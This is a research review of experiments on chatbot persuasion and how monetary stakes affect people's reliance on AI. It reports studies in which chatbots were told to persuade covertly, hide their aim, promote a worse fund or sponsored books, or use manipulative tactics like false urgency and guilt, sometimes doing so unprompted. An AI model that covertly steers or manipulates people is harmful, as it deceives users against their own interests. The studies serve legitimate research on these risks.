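Suppose that p is 0.1, d is 0.8 and a check takes £2 worth of her time. If she could lose £1, checking saves her an average of £0.08, so it isn't worth doing. If she could lose £5,000, checking saves her an average of £400. The break-even point is a potential loss of £25.

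A careful person would accept a chatbot's claim without a second look when £1 is at stake, but might spend an afternoon checking a claim that could cost her £5,000. People who don't check claims in a small-money experiment therefore aren't necessarily gullible, and their behaviour is weak evidence of how closely they would check when the sums are large.

It doesn't follow that people are safe when the sums are large, because what drives her behaviour is her own estimate of p. If the chatbot is so fluent that she expects it to be wrong only once in 5,000 times, a check on a £5,000 decision seems to save her just 80p, and she won't bother. (A low d has the same effect, since no loss is big enough to justify a check that can't reveal anything.)

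The rule assumes that money is equally valuable at every amount and that discovering the error averts the whole loss. Still, it makes the testable prediction that people catch more errors when c is low, meaning that checking takes little effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses a similar cost-benefit account, and one of its experiments compared several kinds of explanation for an AI's answers. With the kind that made mistakes most obvious, people went along with 0% of the wrong answers on average. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people don't defer to an AI when they can easily see that it is wrong.

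### The exam experiment

Long before chatbots, psychologists developed the elaboration likelihood model, which addresses how personal consequences affect persuasion. According to the model, people think hard about a message only when they are motivated and able to. When they do, they respond mainly to the merits of its arguments (the central route to persuasion). Otherwise, they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or likability (the peripheral route).

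Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students believed they were rating the broadcast quality of recorded policy statements. Each heard a man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Half read that the new policies would start the following year, and the other half read that the policies would start in ten years, long after the students had left.

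The researchers also varied the supposed author of the report the recording was based on (a Princeton professor's commission or a local high school class) and whether its eight arguments were strong or weak. The strong arguments used statistics, such as a recovery in test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak ones relied on quotations and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who took the exam and now had a prestigious academic post.

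The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam, in standard deviations. Students in a control group who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| Policy starts | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to sit the exam, replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised agreement by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, while replacing the school class with the expert as the source raised it by about 0.1. Among students who would have left by then, the stronger arguments raised agreement by about 0.3 and the expert source raised it by about 0.7.

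Personal involvement barely changed how persuasive the messages were overall. The average is 0.07 across the top row and −0.03 across the bottom row. But involvement did change which messages worked. The professor's weak case did fairly well with students who had nothing at stake and badly with the others, while the school class's strong case did the opposite. If this carries over to AI, higher stakes would make a chatbot less persuasive if it relies on sounding authoritative and more persuasive if it has a good case.

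Petty and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. People want correct opinions on matters that affect them, so they are willing to put effort into evaluating arguments. They have also usually thought about such matters before, which makes the arguments easier to evaluate. The second reason can't explain much in this experiment. Students were randomly assigned to hear that the exam was imminent or not, so the two groups should have known equally much about it.

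The theory also suggests a way to test whether claim density works because people weigh the claims or because a long list looks like a good case. In a similar experiment by Chaiken (1980), involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after fewer, while uninvolved readers responded to whether the communicator was likable. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments could be a cue, since readers can notice that a message makes many points without considering any of them, so they kept the number at eight and varied the quality. Researchers could do the same with a chatbot by fixing the number of claims and varying both their quality and what the person being persuaded could lose. If the list works as a cue, higher stakes should weaken its effect.

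### How far to trust the model

The exam experiment was small, with about 18 students in each of the eight groups, and the finding that expertise mattered more to uninvolved students only just reached statistical significance. Other experiments found a similar pattern. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, used magazine advertisements endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The arguments for the product mattered more to highly involved readers, and the endorsers mattered more to less involved readers. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* used visual prominence as the cue, and highly involved observers judged the arguments the same way whichever of the two speakers in a conversation stood out.

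But earlier tests of whether personal consequences lead people to evaluate messages fairly gave "somewhat unstable results", according to *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation. It proposes that personal consequences have this effect only when people know little about the topic, and its two experiments gave that idea some support. If that is right, higher stakes could make a novice more even-handed without doing the same for someone who already has a lot of knowledge and opinions to defend.

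Some critics doubt that there are two routes, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued for a single one. The distinction looks less sharp because an expert's endorsement is also evidence. A patient who accepts a surgeon's view because of the surgeon's training may have thought carefully and concluded that this training is the best evidence she has. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, reviewed the research statistically and preferred a model based on Daniel Kahneman's theory of attention, in which mental capacity is elastic. On that view, someone who tries harder might take in more of both the arguments and the cues.

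The most important problem for AI is how this research defines a "strong" argument. Petty and colleagues chose strong arguments from a set that had mostly prompted favourable thoughts in an earlier group of students, and weak ones from a set that had mostly prompted counterarguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) examines whether arguments chosen this way are also good by the standards of argumentation theory, which they need not be. A chatbot's invented statistic could easily pass as a strong argument, because nothing about it looks wrong on reflection. Involvement makes people think harder about what they are told, but that doesn't help if they can only find the error by checking another source.

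Involvement also isn't quite the same as stakes. The students in the top row would have to take the exam if the university introduced it, but their ratings had almost no influence on that decision. A student who wrongly came to favour the exam lost nothing by her mistake. The experiment shows what happens when a topic affects people personally, which is closer to, but not the same as, making a decision where they could lose something by being wrong.

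### Signing a real petition

Most AI persuasion experiments measure only opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, also asked participants to act. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both.

The design was the usual one, except that each persuadee gave her views on a real petition and the organisation behind it, and could sign the petition after the conversation. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. The AI had instructions to get her to sign without revealing this aim. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. To sign, she had to go to a separate page, enter her name and email address, agree to receive updates and press the button, and she could give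 up at any point.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, talking to the persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control chat did. In the second, in March 2026, the difference was 19.7 points. The second experiment used a partly different set of models, instructions and petitions, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months.

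The AI also affected what people did with small sums of money. In the first experiment, people the AI tried to persuade gave about 8p more of their study bonus to the organisation. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave its donation in place when they could redirect the money to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. They clicked slightly more in a tedious task that raised 3p per click, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the child-poverty petition was excluded. In the second experiment, people the AI tried to persuade were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the organisation.

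### What the missing correlation means

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. For each of the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, they estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed reliably from zero.

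With so few data points, this is weak evidence that the true correlation is zero. The standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong positive relationship is possible. Chance error in the estimates also pulls correlations toward zero. In the first experiment, each combination had only about 430 people, so chance alone could shift its signing rate by about two points.

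There is better evidence that opinions and signatures respond to different things. In the first experiment, instructing the AI to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 points). Across the 15 combinations, how much people said they had learned correlated closely with changes in support (0.87) but not with changes in signing (−0.15). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between those two correlations.

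The second experiment compared eight strategies directly. All of them worked, and the differences in signing were modest:

| Strategy | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| All strategies available, with the AI choosing among them | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Leading the person through increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

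The other four strategies fell between the last two rows. They were appealing to emotion, describing the person as someone who acts on her values, asking her to imagine regretting that she did nothing, and giving evidence that individual actions make a difference. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for producing signatures. In the earlier *Science* study, which measured only opinions, a similar instruction ranked first of eight.

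This is likely because the AI changed some people's minds and prompted others to act. In exploratory analyses, it affected opinion mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and signing mostly among people who did.

A hypothetical example shows how this could remove a correlation between changes in opinion and changes in action. Suppose a petition has 100 opponents and 100 supporters. One chatbot moves every opponent from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale of support and has no effect on the supporters. Average opinion rises by 10 points, but nobody signs, because 40 is still opposition. A second chatbot gets 40 supporters to sign who would otherwise have put it off. Signing rises by 20 percentage points, but average opinion doesn't change. Ranking the chatbots by their effect on opinion would wrongly predict which one collects more signatures.

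The result undermines the assumption that a model or technique that does best in an opinion study will also do best when the goal is action. It does not imply that AI changes opinions without changing behaviour, since the AI changed both. Nor does it imply that a person's opinion has no bearing on what she does, because the correlation compares conversations, not people.

It also affects how much we can learn about stakes from the signatures. A supporter who signs after talking to a chatbot has done something she already favoured, and it took a minute and some emails. The chatbot may have prompted her to act without having to resolve any doubts. Someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine has different reasons to hesitate.

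### Giving away a pound

Money is a more natural measure of cost. For the final experiment in their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to the charity after a conversation. Some people talked with a canvasser and others with Claude Opus 4.6, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject.

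Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation from the £1 bonus by 6.6 pence (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6), and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0). The AI persuaded slightly more people to donate than the canvassers did, but most of its lead came from larger donations.

The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy they had also tried in the petition experiments. Persuadees also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the survey, with the largest gap on helping them plan how to act. But people who have just been convinced may rate everything highly, so the ratings don't establish what worked.

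The authors call the outcome "consequential but low-stakes", and the stakes were low compared with the firm's earlier fundraising. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, about £36.50 each. Those donors gave their own money, whereas people in the experiment gave away part of a bonus they had received minutes earlier. By the checking rule, with the same chances as before, someone who risks wasting £1 should put no more than 8p worth of effort into checking what the AI tells her about the charity. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the AI would keep its lead if people had reason to check.

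Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, used even smaller sums. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six short social media posts for six cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. In the first experiment, the human writers were students trained in behavioural science, and an AI-written post received 14.2% of the bonus on average, compared with 12.7% for a human-written post. In the second, the writers were members of the public competing for $10 prizes, and the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%.

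These differences amount to about 0.15 and 0.28 of a cent per post. They don't show how much the posts raised donations, because every participant read appeals, and some of the money that went to AI-written posts may have come from the other charities on the page. The experiments are reasonable evidence that an AI can write a slightly better appeal than these writers could, but they tell us almost nothing about people with something to lose. Still, small stakes like the 10-cent bonus in Caffier and colleagues' study are typical of this research, because testing large sums on hundreds of people is expensive.

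### Experiments that raise the payoff

The best way to test the effect of stakes is to keep the task the same and change what people can win or lose. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this with a chatbot's answers. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

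In three of the five experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to gain 10 cents for each correct answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one and get nothing for declining. The others had no money at stake. Each experiment had between 812 and 853 participants.

| Experiment and access to AI | Declined: no stakes → stakes | Correct: no stakes → stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs announced once, no AI | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
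| Payoffs announced once, AI on request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Reminder at every question, no AI | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| Reminder at every question, AI on request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Reminder at every question, no AI | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| Reminder at every question, AI answer always shown | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Stakes made people defer to the AI less. Participants asked for its advice less often and gave more correct answers. In the experiment with reminders, they asked for advice 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. They also declined to answer more often when the payoffs appeared beside every question. The researchers had expected AI access to weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but found no sign of that in any of the three experiments.

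The improvement was small compared with the harm from the bad advice. In the experiment with reminders and AI on request, participants with money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. Participants without AI would have lost about 3 cents.

People seem to have believed the answers. The effort of checking can't explain the result, because declining was free and took no time. In the experiment that asked about confidence, participants with AI access and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, but only 17% of their answers were correct. In the checking rule's terms, they badly underestimated p, and raising L has little effect on someone who thinks the advice is probably right.

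Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked anything up, so less deference doesn't necessarily mean more checking. Participants who ignored the AI may have simply trusted their own memory. The AI also only gave brief answers to trivia questions and didn't argue for them.

Results on reasoning problems are similar. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of a test in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. They secretly varied whether the AI's answers were accurate. In one experiment, they paid people for each correct answer and told them how they were doing. This changed overall performance, but faulty AI answers still made people less accurate. Because payment and feedback were introduced together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

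The way researchers structure payments may matter as well as the amount. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes some overreliance on AI to the usual incentives in these experiments, which can give people little reason to think for themselves. It reports that alternative incentive schemes significantly reduced this overreliance.

One experiment suggests the opposite. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with suggestions from an image classifier that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group expected a bonus of up to £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other expected up to £4.50, had to meet a stricter accuracy target, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

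People in the higher-stakes group took longer to decide with AI support, but they were no more accurate and went along with the classifier's mistakes more often. When their first diagnosis was right and the classifier was wrong, the median participant kept the correct diagnosis 33% of the time with higher stakes and 42% with lower stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People who took longer were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when stakes were low, but less likely to when stakes were high.

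This may be a fluke, given how few people took part. The design also changed the money, the accuracy target and the severity of the disease together, so it can't show which of them mattered. But the result has a plausible explanation. Participants had to give a diagnosis and could check it only against their own impression of an unfamiliar picture. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. In the film quiz, anyone who had doubts could safely decline. Higher stakes may make people want to be more careful, but how they act on that probably depends on whether they have a better option than the AI.

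None of these experiments involved a chatbot trying to change someone's mind. The closest evidence comes from the first petition experiment, in which Hackenburg and colleagues randomly set the bonus at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. The AI raised donations by 12p with the two larger bonuses. If the four groups were the same size, the overall increase of 8p implies about 4p with the two smaller ones. These increases are roughly 4% of the larger bonuses and 5% of the smaller ones, so the AI's influence doesn't appear to have changed much with the amount, although rounding alone could hide a difference. But a larger bonus mainly gives a person more to donate, without increasing what they would lose by holding a false belief about the petition.

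No published experiment appears to have had a current chatbot argue with people about a single question while randomly varying how much a wrong decision would cost them, at least not with sums large enough to make checking worthwhile. Researchers could offer a £5,000 bonus that a participant forfeits by choosing wrongly, since they can't take £5,000 from her. To afford this, they could pay the bonus to one participant in a hundred, chosen at random. The average amount at stake would then be £50. With the chances used earlier, checking would save her £4 on average, which is more than the £2 it costs. With a £1,000 bonus and the same lottery, it would save her only 80p, so she would have no financial reason to check.

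## Persuasion in financial, health and shopping decisions

Finance and health are high-stakes domains, but a particular choice in either can be trivial. Someone who divides an imaginary $1,000 between two funds for a survey loses nothing if she chooses badly. Conversely, most shopping decisions matter little, but a climber who buys a bad rope could die.

Several research groups have tested how chatbots affect people's choices about investments, supplements and purchases, a few of which have a right answer. When a chatbot was trying to persuade people, they could usually lose a few pounds at most, and only pence in the experiment with the clearest right answer. The stakes were therefore usually small, although these choices sound closer to real life than a question about the voting age.

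### Funds, supplements and policies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the widest-ranging test, with 10,101 people across nine studies. They ran one study for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the US, the UK and India). The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In policy, they rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they divided imaginary money between a steady fund of large, established companies and a riskier fund of newer ones. In health, they picked a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and said whether they preferred a faster-acting supplement or a safer one.

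About a third of the participants then read six information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. With "non-explicit steering", the researchers gave the chatbot this goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. With "explicit steering", they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt.

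Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser, and they could put up some of their bonus. In policy, they could donate up to $3 to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake an extra $1, which would supposedly double, stay the same or halve depending on how their chosen mix of funds had performed in the past. In health, they could give up part or all of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. (British and Indian participants had similar sums in their own currencies.)

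The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictional. American participants in the finance study believed they could lose at most 50 cents, and participants in the health study were not going to take any supplements. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately kept the stakes low because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical.

They report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance study, 327 people who used the explicitly steered chatbot changed sides to agree with it and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Among people who read the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 / 0.54, or 3.44. An odds ratio of 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards.

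The table gives the share of people with each outcome, followed by the odds ratio relative to the cards in brackets. "Changed sides" covers people who initially opposed the side being argued. "Firmed up" covers everyone else, and counts those who moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale.

| Outcome and domain | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
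| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Firmed up: finance | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Firmed up: policy | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Firmed up: health | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Signed or sought advice: finance | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
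| Signed or sought advice: policy | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Signed or sought advice: health | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Put up money: finance | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Put up money: policy | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Put up money: health | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

At changing beliefs, the chatbot did best against the cards in finance, less well in policy and worst in health. With non-explicit steering, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's preferences between supplements (95% interval for the odds ratio 0.58 to 0.93). The effects on action were smaller. The chatbot clearly increased petition signing in policy and staking money in finance, but the other increases could be due to chance.

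Staking money in the finance study also wasn't evidence that the chatbot had harmed anyone. A dollar that is equally likely to double or halve gains 25 cents on average when staked, so people who kept theirs because they distrusted the chatbot probably made the worse choice.

### Why finance came first

Several factors other than people's gullibility about money and caution about health could explain the ranking in the table, and the data support some of them.

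An odds ratio depends on the comparison group as much as on the chatbot, and the cards worked unusually well in health. With explicit steering, 59% of people strengthened their view in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance, the reverse of the ranking by odds ratio. Finance has the highest ratio because so few card readers there strengthened their view. The scale may be part of the reason, because someone who started with 60% of her money in one fund had to end with at least 80% in it to count, and many people dislike putting nearly all their money in one place. Finance also ranks first by the raw share of people who changed sides, but on that measure health ranks ahead of policy.

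Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because they looked like reviews from ordinary users ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), whereas the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions. People's preferences between supplements may also be less stable, so many might have changed their choice without reading anything. A control group that received no information would have separated these explanations.

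The chatbot itself also seems to have performed worse in health. With non-explicit steering, participants rated how knowledgeable it was at 2.78 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and they found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues think that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. (The low ratings could also be a result of its failure to persuade.)

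The invented supplements probably made this worse. If chatbots persuade largely by supplying facts, an invented sleep tablet is a poor subject, because the only information about it is the few lines the researchers wrote. The funds were invented too, but they resembled real ones, so the chatbot could use what it had learned in training about diversification and technology shares.

These results give little evidence that stakes affect persuasion. People could lose only tiny sums in all three domains, and the researchers didn't vary those sums within any domain. The ranking also doesn't follow how serious the subjects are, because finance and health both matter a great deal to people but were at opposite ends of it.

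Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to act on their views in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened those views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not hold in another. But these comparisons pool the people who used the chatbot with those who read the cards, so they don't show whether the chatbot's effect differed between countries.

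### Manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the chatbot used eight manipulative tactics, but only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their automated counting method only on that subject. The chatbot used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% with non-explicit steering, so it sometimes used these tactics without being told to.

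The explicitly steered version of the chatbot used more than three times as much manipulation as the other version but was not clearly more persuasive. In policy, where the tactics were counted, the two versions did about equally well on all four outcomes. In finance, the explicitly steered version did better only at strengthening views.

Health is the exception, with 55% of people changing sides under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering. Manipulation may work better on health, but the two versions differed in other ways. Only the non-explicit version was instructed not to invent misinformation, and with so few facts available about the supplements, being free to make things up might have helped the explicit version. It is impossible to tell without a count of the tactics used in those conversations or a check of the claims.

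Beliefs changed less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it blamed a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The chatbot may have appealed to fear mostly when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that frightening people backfires. The counts of these tactics are also rough, because the language model that made them agreed with human judges on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of deliberately difficult ones.

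### A fund that is always worse

In the DeepMind study, there was no way to tell which fund or supplement a participant should have chosen, because a cautious person and a bold one might reasonably choose differently. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* by making one option worse for everybody.

Their participants set up a savings plan, paying a fixed amount into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged 2 units on every payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

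Suppose someone pays 100 units to either provider. With the first, 98 units reach the fund and she keeps 91% of what they become, so if the index stays flat she gets back 98 × 0.91 = 89.18. With the second, she gets back 94 × 0.97 = 91.18. Both amounts change in proportion to the index, so the second fund leaves her with more money whatever the market does, and economists say that it dominates the first.

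But the first provider is better for someone who pays in only 20 units. It leaves her with 18 × 0.91 = 16.38, while the second leaves her with 14 × 0.97 = 13.58, because the 6-unit charge takes a large part of a small payment. The second provider becomes better between 66 and 67 units. Participants fixed their payments before they saw the exact fees, so each had one right answer that could be found with a calculator.

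The chatbot, GPT-5 mini, had instructions to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. That share rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

Greubel and colleagues also tested human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. Some were ordinary participants and others said they worked as financial advisers. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund.

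| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| People who work as financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Ordinary participants | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot clearly beat the ordinary participants in both directions. Its lead over the professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional, and when the worse fund was promoted the difference could easily have been due to chance.

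It isn't clear what gave the chatbot its advantage. Investors sent it about as many messages as they sent a person (usually just one), and it made similar arguments to the human advisers, though it mentioned the fees somewhat more often. When GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness, the chatbot's advice scored 6.2 out of 9 and the humans' advice 4.7, and this difference accounted for most of the gap in success. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's messages, and it may have scored them higher because they were in its own style.

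The experiment paid real money, but very little of it depended on the choice of fund. Participants earned £4.46 on average, including £2.50 for taking part. The fees and the odds for the index imply that someone who paid in 100 units each time lost about 6p on average by choosing the worse fund, and that nobody could have lost more than 13p. Even an investor who knew the chatbot was wrong half the time would have saved only about 3p by doing the arithmetic, so by the checking rule it was hardly worth doing. The same mistake with a real pension could cost thousands of pounds. In a survey of 836 British retail investors that Greubel and colleagues cite, 54% had used AI to find investment information.

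Greubel and colleagues found that investors who paid in 67 units or more scored higher on financial literacy, and 87.7% of them chose the better fund without advice. Fewer than half did so when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. The researchers therefore doubt that financial literacy is enough to protect people from biased AI advice.

The 87.7% may also have a simpler explanation. Among investors who paid in less, only 28.1% chose the better fund without advice, which is much worse than guessing. Both figures make sense if most people picked the provider with the lower percentage fee, as Greubel and colleagues suggest they may have. That rule of thumb is right for large payments and wrong for small ones. If so, many of the investors who seemed knowledgeable had chosen correctly by luck, and the chatbot talked them out of a rule of thumb rather than a calculation.

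### Sponsored books

Companies have a financial incentive to build chatbots that favour certain products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this works on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

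Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other versions had instructions to steer people towards those books.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed and correctly identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
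| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(The last column is an average accuracy score, which counts people who noticed nothing as zero.)

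Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who picked one, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled that share. When the chatbot was also told to hide its aim, it persuaded fewer people, and hardly anyone noticed that it was trying to persuade them.

The chatbot praised the sponsored books, tied them to what readers had said they liked, and wrote an average of 67 more words about them. These methods differ from the fact-heavy arguments that work on policy questions. The chatbot rarely invented claims outright. In most conversations that ended with a sponsored choice, it had attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign these techniques at random, so readers already drawn to a sponsored book may have prompted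 some of them.

As for what participants could lose, the book was free. After choosing, they could swap it for $1, and about two-thirds did. In a pilot, nearly everybody took the cash when the offer was $2. The book was therefore worth less than a dollar to most of them, and the difference between that book and the next best one was worth less still. (In the end, the researchers couldn't deliver the books and paid out their retail price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

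Readers kept sponsored books about as often in the persuasion versions as in the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction. But sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books should have been as good on average as the rest, and readers would have kept them at about the same rate even if the chatbot had convinced no one. A real advertiser may pay to promote a book that suits the reader worse, and this experiment can't show how many readers would notice.

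### Disclosing a commercial interest

The usual remedy for biased advice is to tell people about the bias. Both experiments tested this, and in both it did surprisingly little. (Telling people that a company profits from the advice is different from telling them that an AI wrote it, which is the subject of a separate set of experiments.)

In the fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues presented one version of the chatbot as a service from the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would earn it. The bank's chatbot was about as influential as the neutral one, whether it promoted the better or the worse fund, although the researchers had expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical. When the chatbot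 promoted the worse fund, disclosure may have kept between 0 and 9 in every 100 investors from choosing it.

Salvi and colleagues also tested a version in which they warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and put a "Sponsored" label on each one it promoted. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower than without the warning and labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. They ran the two versions a few weeks apart, so they didn't randomly assign people between them. It is fairer to say that the labels left most of the chatbot's effect in place than that they made no difference.

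Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot was arguing. That is plausible, and the labels may also give readers too little information. A sceptical reader can use a label to discount the chatbot's praise for a sponsored book, but the label doesn't show her what the chatbot left out when it described the alternatives.

However, it wasn't foolish to ignore the disclosures, since heeding them would have saved people pennies at most. A sponsored book was as likely to suit them as any other, and the bank's chatbot promoted the better fund about half the time. Averaged across both cases, 62.6% of the people it advised chose the better fund, almost the same as the 63.7% of those who had no advice.

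After the shopping experiment, the researchers told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them reconsider taking the dollar instead of their book. In the three versions with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The drop was the same among people who had seen the labels all along, so they apparently learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. The share hardly changed among people who had used the search page.

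### Chatbots with nothing to sell

The persuasive chatbots described so far were all instructed to favour one option. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually use one without such a goal, which may influence them much less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers didn't tell the advisers to push in any direction.

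People rated the chatbot as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations. Yet the average amount they promised did not differ reliably between those who talked to the chatbot (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who got no advice (£30.40). Ratings of how convincing a chatbot is may therefore not show how much it influences people.

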